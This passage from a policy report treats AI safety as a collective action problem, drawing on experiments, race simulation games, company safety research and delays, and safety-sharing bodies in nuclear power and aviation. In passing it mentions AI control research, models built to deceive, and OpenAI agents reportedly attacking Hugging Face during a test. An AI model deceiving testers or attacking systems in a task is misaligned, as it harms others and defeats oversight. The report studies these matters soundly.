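In those experiments, students made one decision and knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better information could still help a group that had started without it. They divided 240 people at an Australian university into groups of six. Each person started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money.

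Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average payment, out of $240 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 (50%) | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 (42%) | 42% |
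| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 (46%) | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 (52%) | 61% |

The wider warning had no clear effect, but the narrower one significantly raised payments in the second half of the game. It also seemed to improve the chance of avoiding the loss, though with only ten groups in each version, that improvement could be due to luck.

Even after the narrower warning, most groups took a large risk to save a little money. Paying $22 each would have guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups reached that total. Most aimed for about $20 each, enough to meet the expected threshold but not the highest possible one.

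Uncertainty reduced contributions by 15% in this game, compared with 49% in Barrett and Dannenberg's German experiments. One possible reason is that members here could see after every round what the others had contributed, though the two games also differed in other ways.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this research to AI developers, who disagree about where unacceptable risk begins. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg found this only for uncertainty about the location. If their result holds for AI, disagreement about how bad a disaster would be does less harm to cooperation than disagreement about which capabilities would make one likely.

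The danger from AI may not have a sharp threshold. If it rises gradually with capability, each developer's restraint reduces it only a little, and developers could face a prisoner's dilemma even if they knew the risks exactly.

### Experts who play companies and governments

Role-playing exercises let people negotiate, spy and break agreements, which these simple games do not. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies that are developing increasingly powerful AI. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and how to use its research capacity, and it can keep some choices secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice.

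*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Companies approaching that stage tended to ignore safety until the end or try to get governments to pay for it. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement.

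When companies published all their research, a race between them almost always followed. In Gan's model, immediate publication has the opposite effect, because no laboratory can get ahead. The players may have expected to gain an advantage by being first to build on the published research.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that sharing safety research did not guarantee its use. Teams could overlook it, lack the skill to apply it, or run out of time to adapt it to their own systems. A clearing-house might therefore need engineers to help weaker members apply the research.

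These games can suggest what could go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how likely it is. The evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the article. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers chose rules that would make companies race ahead unless governments acted early. A team that is cautious in the final turn also has no later chance to win, whereas real companies have a future to protect. Both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training in 2026.

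### How far students can stand in for companies

The exact percentages from these experiments are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave. A winner in the online race had about £2 at stake and two minutes to make each decision, while a company can spend months on a decision worth billions. The online players were also anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect, and no customers, regulators or courts could punish them. Companies may therefore be more careful than the players.

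Managers at AI companies could also be less cooperative than the students. With a threshold between 100 and 200, self-interest alone would have led the students to buy no chips, yet they bought 77. Many bought their ten cheap chips to help the group. Managers who answer to shareholders may feel less free to be generous.

The experiments are a better guide to how behaviour changes when incentives change. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted from the payoffs alone where cooperation would break down, and the students' behaviour changed at that point. Companies that faced the same payoffs would have more time and expertise to work them out. But the students all knew the payoffs, whereas AI companies disagree about theirs.

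### Better evidence or cheaper remedies

None of these experiments included a clearing-house, but the formula from the chip experiments can be used to compare two things a clearing-house might provide. If the loss is *X*, an expensive chip costs *c*, and each chip pays *b* to every member, cooperation is stable when the range is no wider than *X*/(*c* − *b*). In the original game, this limit is 15/0.95 = 15.8 chips.

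If a shared remedy halved the cost of an expensive chip to €0.50, the limit on the width of the threshold range would rise to 33 chips, so groups could cooperate with a threshold between 135 and 165. If the threshold were between 100 and 200, the cost would have to fall by 80%, to €0.20. Without a remedy, better evidence would have to narrow that range to 15 chips. Combining the two would require less of each, since halving the cost would be enough if the evidence also narrowed the range to a third of its original width.

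Evidence could also help by showing that the danger is greater than developers thought. Doubling the expected loss to €30 would raise the limit to 32 chips, about as much as halving the cost would.

Reducing uncertainty about the danger may therefore matter as much as sharing remedies. A clearing-house could, for example, collect accident reports and dangerous-capability test results, and check whether different developers' models become dangerous at a similar level of ability. The chip and warning experiments suggest that vague warnings would achieve little, so developers might need to agree quite precisely on when a model becomes too dangerous to release.

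A clearing-house could also tell members how careful their rivals are. In the online race, players tended to follow a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own, so news that one member was cutting corners might encourage others to cut corners too. News that a rival was being careful might have the opposite effect. The experiment cannot show whether secrecy would be better, because players always saw each other's choices.

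Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers and governments would record in advance how they would respond to particular dangers. Participants may not follow non-binding plans while the danger remains very uncertain, given that only 18% of students kept their pledges when the range was widest. Mengesha suggests that participants could deposit money and lose it if they failed to act as planned.

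## What AI companies have spent on safety and given up for it

If competition leads AI companies to neglect safety, their work should show it. The best measure would be how much money, staff and computing power each company devotes to safety, but researchers have mostly counted papers because papers are public.

### Safety's share of AI research

The most familiar figure is that about 2% of AI articles published between 2018 and 2023 dealt with safety. The annual number of safety articles more than quadrupled in that time, but the rest of AI research was growing too. Both findings come from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research. Semafor had reported the same 2% in April 2024, from an earlier edition of the data.

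The figure is an estimate from a machine-learning model that ETO trained to identify safety articles under a very broad definition. The estimate excludes unpublished research and articles published only in Chinese. ETO acknowledges that there is no widely accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research.

Safety research makes up a higher share of recent papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Its share of accepted papers there rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, using a narrower definition of safety research than ETO's.

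Some writers also credit ETO with finding that companies produce 11% of safety articles, but the biggest AI companies account for much less. For 2019 to 2024, ETO counted 363 safety articles with an author from Google, 326 from Microsoft and 124 from Meta. The ten companies with the most articles had at most 1,787 between them, or about 3% of the roughly 56,000 that ETO's country figures imply. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten, so each had at most 76 articles in six years. They have a larger share of the safety papers at leading conferences. Of the 2,328 accepted since 2019, 74 had an OpenAI author and 51 had an Anthropic author, compared with 107 for Google DeepMind.

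Publication counts like these are a poor measure of effort. A company could double its safety staff without publishing more papers, and one paper may need a thousand times as much computing power as another. A low share of safety papers also isn't enough by itself to show underinvestment, because nobody knows what share would be best for everyone affected.

### Which safety topics companies had reason to study

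The choice of topics may be more revealing than the total. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a preprint server, for papers the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80, assigned each to one topic, and asked whether each topic would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

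| Topic | Papers | Incentive or obstacle for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes models more helpful to customers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers and may lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Allows customers to use models where errors are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes models more reliable, but some of the work is very theoretical |
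| Power-seeking | 3 | Limits on it could make models less useful |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Also helps with privacy law |
| Safety by design | 2 | Takes a long time to pay off |
| Model organisms | 1 | Could alarm the public and create legal liability |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | Nobody knows whom to blame for a failure |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Brings little publicity |

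The safety topic with the most papers also has the clearest commercial use. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. The theory of public goods predicts this, since a company will pay for safety work if it keeps enough of the benefit.

Model organisms are models that researchers build with a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, so that they can study it. A company that does this work learns how its products might be unsafe, and a court may then be more likely to find it negligent if something goes wrong. Liability usually encourages companies to be careful, but here it may discourage them from doing safety research.

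Interpretability fits the commercial explanation less well. Customers rarely notice it, yet it was the subject of almost a quarter of the papers, and most of those came from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than incentives all companies share. Companies also have mixed motives for the work they fund. They need evaluations to show regulators that their models are safe, but they benefit if the evaluations are easy to pass.

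Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting research on model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design, which looks for alternatives to today's methods of building AI. They thought governments and philanthropists might have to fund research on these topics, but expected companies to do more work on control, which aims to prevent harm from a model even if it has goals its developer did not intend.

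The mapping is more than two years old, and it missed some work even at the time, such as DeepMind's published research on how AI systems cooperate, which fell outside the search criteria. Companies may also keep private any findings that could help attackers, foreign governments or competitors. Robustness research is especially likely to stay private because it can show attackers which defences they have to beat.

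### Models that companies held back

In the release-date example, neither company waits, but OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their work in the autumn of 2026 without an agreement between them. The training delay that Lotz reported at OpenAI followed a security incident with one of the company's own models.

Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next frontier Claude model from November to January, a planned delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to alignment and related projects. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco,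 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but kept its existing models on sale.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader replied that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models and needed its computers for later stages of training anyway. In that case, the company would have given up little by pausing. Another reader thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn.

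The delay may also do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, but says the estimate is probably slightly too low. Anthropic could also use the six weeks to make its next model safer and harder to steal, which the estimate does not measure.

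Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it develops a new frontier model, it will not use that model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much each rule would delay two milestones if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

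| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

These delays are longer than the one from the pre-training pause because they would apply to each new model. They are still modest, since researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

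The companies' restraint contradicts a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which no company waits alone for any length of time. It fits better with a model in which waiting hurts a company more the longer it lasts. A company might then accept a short delay alone but refuse a long one unless its rivals accepted it too.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Outsiders can judge a company's caution only if they can see what it is doing. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data but kept the right to redact non-public information from the report.

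METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is an example of leakage, the loss when shared safety knowledge also advances a rival's capabilities. Details of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic would help outsiders judge how quickly the danger is growing, but a competitor could use them to speed up its own work. In the formula for when contributing is worthwhile, *r* is high for this kind of evidence.

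The redactions mattered because the evidence was hard to interpret and other scientists, who might have helped, could not see it. METR notes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what to conclude.

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee described similar problems with an earlier report on several AI companies. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information the companies had provided. When the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many points it had not considered. METR also had to justify its questions in advance, so it was unlikely to find dangers that nobody had thought of. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

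The author would like companies to make all their AI research public, but admits that this would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China.

METR had private access but could still disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This makes it harder for a company to hide bad news by calling it commercially sensitive, although the public still has to trust METR's judgement of evidence it cannot see.

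### What developers say they want

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not call for a pause.

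The signatories gave almost the same reason as in the release-date example. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

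Several signatories added reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The Decoder concluded that the signatories do not really agree.

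OpenAI also responded as a company, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

The statement is good evidence that many people inside these companies believe they face a collective action problem, but weaker evidence that they actually face one. They gave up little by signing, and someone who would race anyway may find it comfortable to blame the competition. The signatories also agreed only that the world should have the option to slow down, which is much easier than agreeing when to use it.

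### Other reasons for doing little safety work

A company might neglect safety even if it had no rivals. Suppose each of three companies is considering a safety project that costs 3. The table shows what the project might be worth under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Value to the company that pays | Value to all three companies | Would one company pay alone? | Would all three agree to fund it? |
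|---|---|---|---|---|
| It protects all three equally | 2 | 6 | No | Yes |
| As above, but they think the danger is a quarter as large | 0.5 | 1.5 | No | No |
| As in the first row, but it has a 10% chance of working | 0.2 | 0.6 | No | No |
| It mainly wins customers from rivals | 4 | 1 | Yes | No |

An outsider could not tell which of the top three rows applied just from seeing that nobody had funded the project. An agreement to share the cost would help only in the first row, because only that row is a collective action problem. In the last row, the company gains 4, but 3 of that is business its rivals lose. Competition leads it to do safety work that the three companies together would rather avoid, though the public may benefit.

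If beliefs about risk explain the low spending, a company should do more when it becomes more worried, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's recent conduct fits this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive said he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then delayed training and moved its staff without waiting for others to do the same.

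People who worry about AI still disagree about how much caution it requires. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping development would be neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and favors stopping AI research as soon as possible to make time for an international agreement. Two companies that disagreed this much might never accept the same limit, even if each could trust the other to keep it.

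If a lack of good projects limits companies' safety work, that work should grow as the opportunities improve. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers would not have known how to use the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight. But a shortage of projects cannot explain everything that companies neglected. Delaney and colleagues expected work on model organisms to remain unattractive to companies, even though Anthropic's researchers had pioneered it.

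If safety has commercial value, companies should compete to provide the kinds that customers, investors and recruits can see. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few recruits mention it. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its delay and waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be costly.

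Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company trying to lead on safety from the front of the field also makes its rivals build advanced AI faster. He adds that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Recruits may also exaggerate how much they care about a practice because they want to fit in.

Companies could race even if they didn't care about profit. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, a reader imagined a developer that thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if the developer builds it and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Suppose two developers each believe this about themselves and are equally likely to win. Each expects a 70% chance of a good outcome if both race and 60% if it drops out, so neither drops out. If both thought that slowing down together would raise the chance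 to 90%, they would have a collective action problem only because each trusts itself more than the other.

One way to separate these explanations is to compare what a company does alone with what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the next one, but its chief executive wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Fear of falling behind would produce that gap, whereas low concern about risk or a lack of useful projects would not. But the gap could also exist because the 14-day wait is an experiment, as Anthropic describes it, or because a rule that slows everyone would help a leading company keep its lead. A better test would be whether Anthropic lengthened its own wait after its rivals had agreed to match it.

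## How clearing-houses and shared safety bodies worked in other industries

Rivals in other fields have shared safety information for decades. Countries that trade in genetically modified crops share this information under a treaty. Nuclear power companies inspect each other's plants, banks warn each other about hackers, and pilots report their own mistakes.

### A treaty duty that countries often neglect

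The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty about moving living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds, between countries. Its roughly 173 member countries must post their biosafety laws, import decisions and reports of any illegal or accidental shipments on a public website, the Biosafety Clearing-House. A government deciding whether to admit a new kind of maize can then look up what others decided.

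Members also send periodic reports to the treaty's secretariat, which can check them against the website. The Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's *Review of consistency of information between the fourth national reports* (2024) compared the reports of 145 members with what they had posted.

| Information that members must post | Members that reported having some | Posted none of it | Posted at least one record |
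|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals to import organisms for release into the environment | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Decisions on organisms for food, feed or processing | 33 | 19 | 14 |
| Illegal shipments | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Releases that may have crossed a border by accident | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Some of the gaps arose because officials ticked the wrong box or filed a decision under another heading. Three of the seven countries with accidental releases said they had always notified the clearing-house, but it had no record from any of them. Other countries did not post cases they thought were harmless, such as the genetically modified petunias found across Europe in 2017.

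Neglect explains these missing records at least as well as concealment does. Governments left out import approvals, which are not embarrassing, about as often as illegal shipments (86% posted no approvals and 82% posted no illegal shipments). Posting a record takes an official's time and mainly helps other countries, so governments have a reason to free-ride even when no trade secret is at stake. Poorer members may also lack the staff. In 2005 the GEF Independent Evaluation Office found that projects to help countries set up biosafety systems had too few resources.

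The treaty has weak means of enforcement. In a decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the members reminded each other of their obligations and urged each other to make their records consistent. A compliance committee also writes to governments that fall behind. According to the convention's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026), 69% of members submitted their latest national report by the February deadline and 78% had by June. The committee believes its work has made the website more complete, but records of illegal and accidental shipments were again missing in many cases.

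Funding may improve reporting more than formal cautions do. The members had formally cautioned Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea for not reporting. Belize and Libya accepted funding to prepare their reports and have now caught up, while Papua New Guinea still has three reports outstanding. This is weak evidence because it covers only three countries, and governments that accept help may be more willing to report even without it.

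Some of the countries that matter most to the treaty had also not joined by its seventh meeting. The Convention on Biological Diversity lists Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States among the non-members at that meeting, and several of them are among the largest growers of genetically modified crops.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators could not tell what was happening inside the reactor, and part of its core melted. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) notes that safety-relevant information already existed within the system. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made a similar mistake and caught it in time, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

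A presidential commission told the nuclear power industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a model for oil companies. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO worked when it covered 26 utilities with 104 reactors at 66 sites.

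An INPO team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. A third of them are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. Engineers therefore learn from the plants they inspect and take what they learn back to their own employers. INPO also posts useful lessons on a private website, without naming the plant they came from.

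The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows inspection results only to chief executives and site managers, though it tells the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems. Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and reveals every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1, 40% to 50% get a 2, and 10% to 15% get a 3 or 4. An executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no site has received one since the late 1980s.

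*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, although membership is voluntary, and that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding. This record is limited evidence that INPO prevented accidents. Even if the whole American fleet had a 1% chance of a serious accident each year without INPO, the chance of no serious accident in 46 years would be 63% (0.99 to the power of 46).

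Smaller failures happen often enough to measure. According to Camacho, a 1998 MIT analysis found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility can profit from following INPO's advice.

The nuclear industry's improvement was not due to INPO alone. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how, after Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed at least two of its own staff at every plant and began to calculate the probabilities of different accidents. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives the utilities most of the credit for the improvement.

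American utilities also had little to lose by helping each other. In 1979 most had a regional monopoly, so a plant in Ohio lost no customers when a plant in Georgia ran better. In the earlier formula for when contributing is worthwhile, *r* is what a contributor loses for each rival it helps. For these utilities, *r* was close to zero.

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the nuclear industry founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which INPO shares operating data with plants abroad.

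### How insurance gave operators a stake in each other

American law requires nuclear operators to buy as much private insurance as the market offers. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators have to help pay the rest through what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls retrospective premiums. Reddy argues that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety and was one reason INPO was founded.

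Suppose an accident costs $10 billion more than the private insurance covers, and the owners of 100 reactors split the excess equally, paying $100 million per reactor. If one careless operator has a 1% chance of such an accident each year, that risk costs every other owner an expected $1 million a year per reactor. The other owners therefore have a reason to spend money on making that operator more careful. But the law caps the industry's total liability, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out, so the operators would not pay for the worst accidents in full.

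Insurers also add some pressure. According to Camacho, they refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

Newcomers are now putting this system under strain. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO had developed for much larger reactors. A former regulator told Camacho that start-ups question any cost that does not directly help their profits. Devanney, a critic of INPO, instead blames the institute, arguing that the big utilities control it and have little wish to welcome competitors, and that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. An AI clearing-house run by the leading developers could face the same objection.

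### Banks that warn each other about hackers

Information sharing and analysis centres collect warnings about cyberattacks from companies in one industry and pass them to the rest. A presidential directive encouraged American industries to set up these centres in 1998, and financial companies opened one the following year. Membership is usually voluntary. Members report technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Colour codes show how widely recipients may share a warning.

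Suppose a criminal uses the same trick on 50 banks, one each day, and each attack costs the victim 2 units. If no victim warns the others, the banks lose 100 units. If the first victim sends out a warning and the others need two days to block the trick, only three banks are hit and the total loss is 6 units. The first victim gains nothing from its own warning, but next time it has only a 1 in 50 chance of being first and a 47 in 50 chance of being one of the banks that a warning saves, so it has good reason to keep the exchange of warnings going.

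AI developers would not take turns in this way. If one laboratory is usually ahead, it will usually be the one with something to contribute. Sharing information about attacks on the laboratories themselves may work better, because a thief who tries to steal one company's model may try the same method on the next.

It is hard to tell how much these centres achieve, because they can count the warnings they send but not the attacks those warnings prevented. Mengesha sees their value in having a channel ready before a crisis. In the United States, a government agency leads each critical sector and brings its companies together regularly, so the companies already know whom to call during an attack.

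### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when air traffic control expected them to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

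The Federal Aviation Administration set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975, but many pilots did not trust an agency that could also punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports. It removes names and other identifying details, warns the industry about urgent hazards and puts reports in a public database. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send in about 100,000 reports a year.

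Reporting is voluntary, but a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The database shows what can go wrong, but not how often. If reports about one runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or more pilots may have chosen to report. It is just as hard to tell how many crashes the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved since 1976.

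*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers have studied incident reporting in aviation and nuclear power as a model for reporting AI accidents and near misses. However, an engineer who describes how a model deceived its testers may also reveal to competitors how the company trained it, whereas a pilot's report of a misread instruction reveals nothing that helps a rival airline win passengers.

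### CERN and the climate panel

None of these systems mainly produces new research. *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) compares two international bodies that focus on research, the physics laboratory CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Frazier thinks the IPCC is the more realistic model for AI.

A small group of European countries founded CERN in the 1950s, when enthusiasm for international institutions was high. Its convention limits CERN to pure science and rules out military work. Members pay according to national income, but each has one vote and none is guaranteed contracts in return. Several members closed their own physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to CERN.

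Frazier doubts that countries would do the same for AI. Particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value, whereas governments see leadership in AI as a source of wealth and power. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips, and even friendly countries such as the United States and Japan have trouble sharing sensitive research.

Volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports, and other experts and governments comment on the drafts. For one part of its fifth report, 659 experts reviewed the first draft, and 800 experts and 26 governments reviewed the second. All 195 member governments have a say in how the panel works, which Frazier thinks makes them more likely to act on its findings.

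The IPCC model has drawbacks too. A full assessment takes six or seven years, which is far too slow for AI, and AI experts may not volunteer when companies pay them so well. The IPCC also depends on voluntary funding. In 2017 the United States withdrew $2 million, nearly half of the panel's annual operating costs.

Critics cited in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, doubt that AI is ready for a panel like the IPCC. The IPCC followed almost two decades of international climate assessments, and researchers already had good data and understood the basic mechanisms. By contrast, companies own much of the evidence about AI.

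### Conditions that recur, and whether AI meets them

In all four sharing systems, one member's failure hurts the others, though how badly varies a lot. None of the other conditions below is present in all four.

| | Disaster beforehand | Confidentiality | Legal duty to contribute | Pressure from insurers | One member's failure hurts others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety Clearing-House | No | No | Yes | No | Slightly |
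| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Severely |
| Cybersecurity centres | No single one | Yes | Usually not | Some | Somewhat |
| Aviation reporting | Yes | For the reporter | No | No | Somewhat |

Confidentiality would be harder to provide in AI. INPO can hide a plant's identity among 66 sites. If four leading developers shared findings anonymously, each would know that another developer's finding came from one of three companies, and the content might well reveal which one. INPO also keeps a plant's problems from the public while showing them to other operators. An AI developer may worry more about other developers seeing its problems than about the public seeing them. The head of ExxonMobil told the oil spill commission that "Safety is not proprietary", meaning that his company shared its best practices, but Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it thought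 that evidence could help competitors.

**A shared reputation** gives nuclear operators a strong reason to cooperate, because the public tends to blame the whole technology for one accident. The Fukushima disaster in Japan led Germany to give up nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole AI industry's reputation too. But AI companies compete for the same customers, so a company with a good safety record might gain business from a rival's accident, unless the accident was bad enough to bring strict rules for everyone.

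A legal duty to contribute can work when doing so is easy and safe, though it achieved little for the Biosafety Clearing-House. Since 2017 the US Treasury has required insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. An outside organisation collects and anonymises the answers, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, according to AI Frontiers.

A duty to share AI findings would be harder to enforce, because a clearing-house would not know which discoveries a company had made. The biosafety secretariat knew which decisions were missing because countries had listed them in a separate report, and the Treasury knows which insurers have not replied. An AI clearing-house could more easily require the results of specified tests, because it would see which results were missing.

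**Pressure from insurers** has shaped safety in other industries. Fire insurers founded the main American body for fire codes in 1896 and still base premiums on how strictly each community enforces those codes, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers are less willing to cover AI. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, they could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in a widely used model. New standard forms let them exclude generative AI from ordinary liability policies.

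Making AI developers share the cost of accidents, as nuclear operators do, would not be enough to make them share findings worth billions to a rival. Suppose four developers equally split any accident costs above their insurance, and one has a finding that would cut a rival's annual risk of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. If an accident would cost $10 billion above insurance, each developer's share would be $2.5 billion, so sharing the finding would save the contributor an average of 0.005 × $2.5 billion = $12.5 million a year. If the finding would also help the rival take $1 billion a year in profit from the contributor, the cost above insurance would have to reach $800 billion before sharing was worthwhile. If the finding had no commercial value, saving $12.5 million a year could be enough reason to share it.

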